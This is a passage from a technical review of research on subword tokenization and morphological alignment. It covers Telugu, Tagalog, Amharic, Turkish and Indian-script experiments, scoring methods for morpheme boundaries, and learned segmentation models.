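To separate the effects of algorithm and alignment, Vemula, Sharma and Krishnamurthy (2025) varied both in *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology*. They trained 72 small BERT-type models on Telugu, Hindi and English, using 10 million sentences per language. Telugu is the most interesting of the three because it adds several suffixes to a stem. Some of the tokenizers worked on plain text, and others on text already split into morphemes by either Morfessor, which finds recurring word parts statistically, or a rule-based analyser of Telugu.

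No list of correct Telugu segmentations existed, so the researchers made one. They took word forms from the rule-based analyser, dropped those whose parts don't spell out the word, and checked the rest by hand. This left 634 derived words and 7,458 inflected ones. For example, the word ādhārapaḍatāmu, roughly "we depend", should be split into ādhārapaḍa + tā + mu. With a vocabulary of 16,384 entries, Unigram splits it into ādhārapaḍa + tāmu, missing the boundary between tā and mu. BPE splits it into ādhāra + paḍa + tāmu, missing the same boundary and adding a cut inside the stem. One weakness of the list is that the analyser that supplied the word forms also prepared the text for some of the tokenizers under test.

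The table shows the average Telugu score over all tasks for three vocabulary sizes.

| Tokenizer | 8,192 entries | 16,384 entries | 50,277 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 66.4 | 65.0 | 65.8 |
| BPE after Morfessor | 68.2 | 67.1 | 67.3 |
| BPE after the analyser | 67.7 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| Unigram | 73.3 | 74.8 | 77.3 |
| Unigram after Morfessor | 73.7 | 74.1 | 75.6 |
| Unigram after the analyser | 73.9 | 74.4 | 74.3 |
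| Whole words only | 66.0 | 66.4 | 70.4 |

Splitting the text into morphemes before applying BPE raised the score by at most about two points. With Unigram, the same step had little effect when the vocabulary was small and lowered the score when it was large. Replacing BPE with Unigram raised the score by 7 to 11.5 points.

Across the 18 Telugu tokenizers that use BPE or Unigram, better alignment went with better scores, with a rank correlation of .47. Part of this correlation again comes from the algorithm, because Unigram has both better alignment and better scores. After Vemula and colleagues controlled for the algorithm and the preparation of the text, alignment still predicted scores on the tasks closest to grammar (labelling parts of speech, finding names and working out which word depends on which), with p = .033, but not on the other tasks. This result is modest, since it comes from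 18 data points and many tests, and the researchers call this part exploratory.

The 11-point BPE gap also looks oddly large, since Gow-Smith and colleagues found only about one point between the two algorithms in English. In this study, BPE barely beat a tokenizer that splits text into characters, and with the largest vocabulary it lost to one that replaces every word outside its list with an "unknown" token. Something may have gone wrong with BPE in this set-up, so the 11 points are a poor guide to what other languages would gain.

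*Preserving Morphemes* (2026), a study of Nepali, points out another problem with comparing tokenizers. A tokenizer that splits the same text into more tokens gives its model more training steps in each pass. Splitting the text with Papaya, a program that marks morphemes, produced 16.3% more steps than plain BPE, so the researchers also trained a plain BPE model for the larger number of steps. Using Papaya before Unigram raised the F1 score for morpheme boundaries from .525 to .783, but scores on tasks such as finding names and labelling parts of speech changed by less than half a point.

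### Tagalog: boundaries scrambled on purpose

None of these designs shows whether the cuts have to be linguistically correct. A tokenizer that uses morphemes might help only because it treats certain words specially. *Does Morphological Correctness Matter for Tokenization?* (Antall and Saha, October 2026) added a control tokenizer that treats the same words in the same special way but cuts them in the wrong places.

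Tagalog is a good language for comparing tokenizers because some of its affixes go inside the stem. Sulat, "write", becomes sumulat, "wrote", with the infix -um- after the first letter, and sinulat, "was written", with -in-. BPE can only join neighbouring symbols, so it can never produce sulat as one piece of "sumulat". Antall and Saha's tokenizer first splits "sumulat" into sulat and a marker for "um, inserted after letter 1". BPE then learns merges only within these parts.

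The control removes the wrong letters from each word. For "sumulat", a program picks at random one of five other strings to remove, which leaves smulat, slat, suulat, sulat or sumlat, and a marker records the removed letters and their position. The program makes the same choice every time the word appears. The scrambled version therefore splits exactly the same words as the correct one, into the same number of parts, and the original text can still be recovered exactly. But related words usually no longer share a stem, since "sinulat" becomes snulat, slat, siulat, silat or sinlat.

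One of the five options for "sumulat" leaves the real root, sulat. The same can happen with any -um- word whose root has u as its first vowel. Antall and Saha checked that the removed string always differs from the true infix in position or length, but this cut passes that check. The scramble therefore produces some correct roots, which would make it look slightly better than it should.

The researchers trained small translation models, with 1.1 to 1.9 million parameters, on 30,000 pairs of English and Tagalog sentences. They compared tokenizers at three matched levels of tokens per character, so that none could score higher just by splitting text into smaller pieces. They scored the translations with chrF++, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation in short strings of letters and words, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each reported score is the average of three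 runs.

| Tokens per character | BPE | Correct infixes | Scrambled infixes | Gain, correct | Gain, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.319 | 10.44 | 11.35 | not run | +0.84 | not run |
| 0.379 | 9.29 | 10.48 | 10.62 | +1.49 | +1.54 |
| 0.438 | 7.48 | 10.93 | 10.24 | +3.40 | +2.74 |

The gains are averages over single sentences, so they differ a little from the gaps between the columns. Antall and Saha call the last level the coarsest, although it has the most tokens per character and therefore the shortest pieces. The gain grows because BPE gets worse as its vocabulary shrinks, while the scores with correct infixes hardly change.

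The correct infixes beat BPE at all three levels, and the scrambled ones did about as well. The scrambled version was 0.055 points ahead of the correct one at the middle level and 0.661 points behind at the last. These differences are much smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same model, which had a standard deviation of about 3 points at the middle level and 2 at the last. The gains over BPE at the first two levels are also within this variation, and only the +3.40 gain at the last level is clearly outside it.

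Antall and Saha don't conclude that correct and scrambled cuts are equally good. To show that, they would have had to set a margin in advance for what counts as a negligible difference, and then show that the true difference lies within it. They set no margin, and with three runs per tokenizer, they could easily have missed a real advantage of a point.

Antall and Saha's best guess is that consistency helped, because both versions always cut a given word the same way. That seems weak, since ordinary BPE does this too. BPE fails to cut related words alike, but so does the scramble. Antall and Saha admit that they haven't isolated consistency from the other things the two versions share, such as the choice of which words to split.

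The infix analysis also applies to only 1.63% of the words in the text. That seems too few to produce a gain of 3.4 points, so something else in the new tokenizer probably accounts for much of it. For example, it needed 16% to 33% more vocabulary entries than BPE to reach the same number of tokens per character. Because so few words are affected, a benefit from correct infixes would also be difficult to see in an average over whole sentences.

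Scrambling did lower scores on a second task, finding names in Tagalog sentences. At the middle level, the scrambled version scored 2.3 F1 points below the correct one, about twice the variation between runs. But the correct version didn't reliably beat BPE, and at the last level the difference nearly vanished.

### Amharic: correct roots did help

A month later, the same two researchers ran a similar control on Amharic and got a different result (Antall and Saha, 2026, *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?*). They chose Amharic because, like Arabic, it builds words by fitting vowels around a root of consonants. The root s-b-r gives säbbärä, "he broke", and säbari, "breaker". Each written symbol combines a consonant with a vowel, so the root doesn't appear as the same string of symbols in both words. The researchers' tokenizer gives a word one token for its root and another for its vowel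 pattern. The control keeps everything else the same but assigns each word a random root.

With S for a tokenizer's score, the gain over BPE splits into two parts:

S(correct) − S(BPE) = [S(scrambled) − S(BPE)] + [S(correct) − S(scrambled)]

On finding names in news text, the tokenizer with correct roots raised F1 by 9.11 points. Of that gain, 4.25 points came from effects that any tokenizer of this shape would have, mainly splitting words into smaller pieces. The correct roots supplied the other 4.86 points, a little more than half. Without a scrambled version of the tokenizer for comparison, we would know the total gain but not how much each part contributed.

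The researchers then rebuilt the experiment with new code and another source of roots. Correct roots beat scrambled ones by 4.65 points and were ahead in all five runs. One run with correct roots scored unusually high, at 29.4 compared with 21.3 to 23.7 for the other four, but the advantage was still 3.68 without it. The part of the original gain that came from splitting words more finely became a loss.

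The Amharic results most likely differ from the Tagalog results because the tokenizers affected such different shares of the words. In the first Amharic experiment, the new tokenizer broke down 71% of the words in the text, compared with 1.63% in Tagalog. The tasks also differed. In both studies, the correct analysis helped only with finding names, if it helped at all, which isn't enough to show that a model understands words better.

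The Amharic study also found that the method of labeling words made of several tokens affected results more than the choice of tokenizer. A program can read the hidden state at the word's first token, which is the usual practice, or average the hidden states of all its tokens. In the small models trained from scratch, switching between these methods changed F1 by up to 13.4 points and reversed every comparison between the root tokenizers and BPE. In two larger pretrained models, it changed F1 by less than a point. Many papers on tokenizers don't report which method they used, so some published results for or against splitting words into morphemes may be due to this choice.

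### Seventy languages and a negative correlation

Comparing existing models takes less compute than training many new ones. *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor, 2025) examined whether a model does better in languages whose words its tokenizer splits at morpheme boundaries. The study used published scores of Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma 3, BLOOM and XGLM on seven tasks.

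The correct boundaries come from comparing each word with its dictionary form. "Launched" and "launch" share their first six letters, so the correct cut is launch + ed. Recall is the share of correct boundaries that the tokenizer finds, and precision is the share of its cuts that are correct. If a tokenizer cuts "books" into boo, k, s, its recall is 1 because it found the only correct boundary, before the s, and its precision is 1/2 because its other cut is wrong.

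The correlation between alignment and performance was negative and very small. The statistical model explained 2.4% of the variation in scores when the researchers measured alignment by recall and 0.5% when they measured it by precision. They conclude that alignment alone is a weak indicator of how good a tokenizer is for a language model, but they consider the question open.

The negative relationship may come from how the measure works, since it seems unlikely that splitting words in the right places does harm. A tokenizer that cuts words into tiny pieces hits many correct boundaries by accident. Llama 2 had the highest recall of the five tokenizers (.56) but a precision of only .13, which Arnett and colleagues attribute to splitting words far too finely. The languages a tokenizer splits this way tend to be those the model knows badly, so high recall can go with poor performance. The researchers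 controlled for each language's share of the training text, but for most of the models they had only outside estimates of it.

All five tokenizers also scored low on precision, between .11 and .23. They mostly cut words in the wrong place, so comparing them gives little evidence about a tokenizer that cuts in the right place. The models differ in training text and size too, so the comparison is more between whole models than between tokenizers.

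### One Turkish word, scored three ways

A few months later, Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) replied to the earlier version of this work, Arnett and Bergen's study of 22 languages, in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*. They first object to the alignment score that study had introduced, because it checked only the boundary between the stem and whatever follows it, and counted only recall.

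The Turkish word "arabaları", which can mean "his cars", shows the problem. It has three parts: araba (car), lar (plural) and ı (his). The table shows how four ways of splitting the word score under three rules: the 22-language rule, the rule from the 70-language study, and F1 over all the boundaries, which Poelman and colleagues recommend.

| Cut | 22-language score | 70-language precision / recall | F1, all boundaries |
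|---|---|---|---|
| araba, lar, ı | 1 | 1/2 and 1 | 1.00 |
| araba, ları | 1 | 1 and 1 | .67 |
| arabalar, ı | 0 | 0 and 0 | .67 |
| a, r, a, b, a, l, a, r, ı | 1 | 1/8 and 1 | .40 |

Poelman and colleagues print .5 for the two middle cuts, but that is the recall, and the F1 formula gives .67. The oldest rule gives a perfect score to a word split into single letters. The newer rule fixes this by adding precision, but it treats everything after the dictionary form "araba" as one suffix. As a result, the correct segmentation loses points for the cut between "lar" and "ı" and scores lower than one that joins two suffixes.

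Poelman and colleagues measured how much the uncounted boundaries matter. In German words with at least three morphemes, the Unigram tokenizers they tested found 89% of the boundaries between stem and suffix but only 18% of the other boundaries. The figures were 86% and 45% in English, and 71% and 44% in Hungarian. The gap was smaller in Turkish, at 33% and 28%. A language that stacks suffixes has many more of these other boundaries, so a score that ignores them overstates how well its tokenizer does.

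Poelman and colleagues' second objection is that several things changed at once between Arnett and Bergen's comparisons. Arnett and Bergen had tested three explanations for why models seem to do worse in languages that stack suffixes: poor alignment, poor use of the vocabulary and too little training data. They favoured the last. But each test used a different set of languages, with only three languages in all of them, and the vocabulary size and the tokenizers' training data also varied. Any of these differences could have produced the result. Poelman and colleagues also doubt that anyone can fairly compare how well two models predict text in two different languages, because the texts differ in difficulty.

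This evidence shows that the earlier null results relied on a poor measure of alignment, not that alignment improves performance. The 70-language study was published before the reply and only partly answers it. Some newer work has changed its method in response to the reply. For example, *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) uses the F1 score over all boundaries.

### Words that fall apart into bytes

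Tokenizers often break words into tiny pieces in scripts other than the Latin alphabet. When a character is missing from the vocabulary, many tokenizers replace it with the bytes that encode it, which is called byte fallback. Characters in Indian scripts take three bytes each. Byte fallback guarantees that the model can read any text, but the input may then be almost entirely bytes.

In *Efficiency Measured in English* (October 2026), Pramod counted tokens in parallel sentences in eleven scripts. The main subject was TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model that uses Llama 2's 32,000-entry tokenizer. The last column shows how many words fit into the 2,048 tokens that TinyLlama can read at once.

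| Script | Tokens per word | Tokens that are raw bytes | Words that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 1.34 | 0% | 1,528 |
| Devanagari (Hindi and others) | 6.67 | 9.6% | 307 |
| Odia | 18.02 | 93.6% | 114 |
| Telugu | 21.04 | 91.2% | 97 |
| Kannada | 22.60 | 89.4% | 91 |

Developers usually check whether a tokenizer can handle a language by measuring the share of "unknown" tokens it produces. That share is 0% for every script in the table, because byte fallback never produces unknown tokens. A developer who checks only this number would not notice that the tokenizer splits a Kannada word into 23 pieces.

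A low number of tokens can also be misleading. A multilingual version of BERT uses 1.10 tokens per Odia word, its lowest count for any script, but 87.9% of those tokens are "unknown", so they lose information about the words that TinyLlama's tokens keep. MuRIL, which has a vocabulary made for Indian languages and about a fifth of TinyLlama's parameters, uses 1.75 tokens per Kannada word, with no unknown tokens.

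A word split into single bytes has a cut at every morpheme boundary, so it gets perfect recall. This is the most extreme form of the scoring problem, and it affects the languages that a small model has been trained on least.

Pramod measured only the tokenizers, and didn't test how much worse TinyLlama does at any task in Kannada. TinyLlama is also an old, small model. Larger vocabularies have reduced the problem but haven't removed it. Ghosh and Jyothi found that Qwen's tokenizer still splits Gujarati almost into single characters.

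### Cuts that a model learns while training

If nobody knows which cuts are best, a model could choose them itself. Meyer (2026), in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, entered two such models in the 2026 BabyLM challenge. FlexiTokens picks one set of cuts for a text. Meyer's models consider every possible way to cut each word and add up the probabilities:

p(text) = sum of p(T) over all segmentations T

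A long text has far too many segmentations to list, but the sum can run from left to right. Take the word "dogs". Let a₃ be the total probability of its first three letters over all their segmentations, and likewise for a₂ and a₁. The last piece of the word must be s, gs, ogs or dogs, so

a₄ = a₃ × p(s) + a₂ × p(gs) + a₁ × p(ogs) + p(dogs)

where each p depends on the letters that come before the piece. Training raises this total, and the cuts that predict the text best come to dominate it. To keep the computation manageable, a piece can have at most five letters.

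Meyer built one model on GPT-2's design, which predicts the next piece, and one on DeBERTa's, a BERT-type design that fills in hidden words. The baselines use the same designs with a fixed tokenizer. The scores below are averaged separately over tests that need no further training and tasks with fine-tuning. Guessing scores 42.9 on the tests that need no further training.

| Training text | Design | No fine-tuning: fixed | Learned cuts | Fine-tuned: fixed | Learned cuts |
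|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million words | GPT-2 | 50.6 | 50.8 | 67.8 | 67.1 |
| 100 million words | DeBERTa | 49.4 | 53.7 | 70.9 | 70.4 |
| 10 million words | GPT-2 | 46.5 | 47.2 | 63.8 | 66.6 |
| 10 million words | DeBERTa | 46.6 | 46.5 | 63.1 | 63.9 |

The clear gains are 4.3 points for DeBERTa with more text and 2.8 points for GPT-2 with less text. The other six differences are under a point. However, the DeBERTa version took about five times as much computing time as its baseline.

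The learned cuts moved towards morpheme boundaries during training but stopped improving while still far from matching them. Meyer reports that the models' F1 ended up between that of random cuts (11.6%) and that of Morfessor (42.9%) on the same English words. The models separated "-ing" in some words, but the GPT-2 version also cut "playing" into playi + ng. The five-letter limit forces some bad cuts, because a word like "kitchen" has to be split somewhere. Both models used more pieces per word than the baseline tokenizer.

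Similar models for other languages behaved in much the same way. In *The Learning Dynamics of Subword Segmentation for Morphologically Diverse Languages*, Meyer and Buys (2025) trained them on English, Setswana and isiXhosa. Setswana writes many morphemes as separate words, while isiXhosa joins them into long words. The segmentation of Setswana settled early, at 1.66 pieces per word, while that of isiXhosa kept changing and reached 3.05. About a third of the way through training, the isiXhosa model began to find more of the true morpheme boundaries, but it also made more cuts in the wrong places.

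When Meyer and Buys fine-tuned the isiXhosa model to turn database entries into sentences, the way it split words changed again. It began to split names almost letter by letter, which makes sense for words without morphemes. It scored 19.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference sentences, while the best of five models with fixed units scored 13.2. The tests were small (378 examples for this task), and training took about ten times as long.

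A model that learns where to split text ends up with units between morphemes and small frequent strings. This is weak evidence against morphemes as the ideal unit for predicting text. It isn't evidence about whether a model captures the meaning of a rare word, since rare words contribute almost nothing to the training objective.

### Why an average can miss harm to rare words

Most of the results above are averages over running text, which consists mainly of common words. Splitting a common word in the wrong place lowers the alignment score but does little harm, because the model learns the whole sequence of pieces, as BERT presumably did with "mob", "##ili", "##ze". The alignment scores for the 70 languages also cover mainly inflected forms such as "books" and "launched", and include very few derived words like "overseasoned".

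Benchmark averages hide effects on rare words even when a single model reads the same text in different tokens, and comparing separately trained models adds noise between runs. If better word splits raise a model's success from 40% to 70% on the one question in a hundred that depends on a rare derived word, its overall score rises by 0.3 points. If repeated training runs also differ by a standard deviation of one point, about what Antall and Saha found for names in Tagalog, a researcher would need roughly 90 runs with each tokenizer for that difference to reach two standard errors, whereas the studies here used three to five.

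*MinGram* (2026), a comparison of English tokenizers, had this limit. It clearly ranked the tokenizers by how well their models predicted text, but the task scores were too noisy to separate most of them.

Gains and losses can also cancel out in an average. In Telugu, splitting words into morphemes before applying Unigram lowered the average by three points with the largest vocabulary, perhaps because it broke up common words that Unigram would have kept whole. Rare words may have gained from the same change, but the average wouldn't show it.

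The best evidence that both things happen at once is a pair of models from Gow-Smith and colleagues, the largest they trained with and without BERT's ## marks. The two did about equally well on the titles of scientific papers, but the one that split words better was still ahead on isolated rare derived words. Testing only on titles would have missed this difference.
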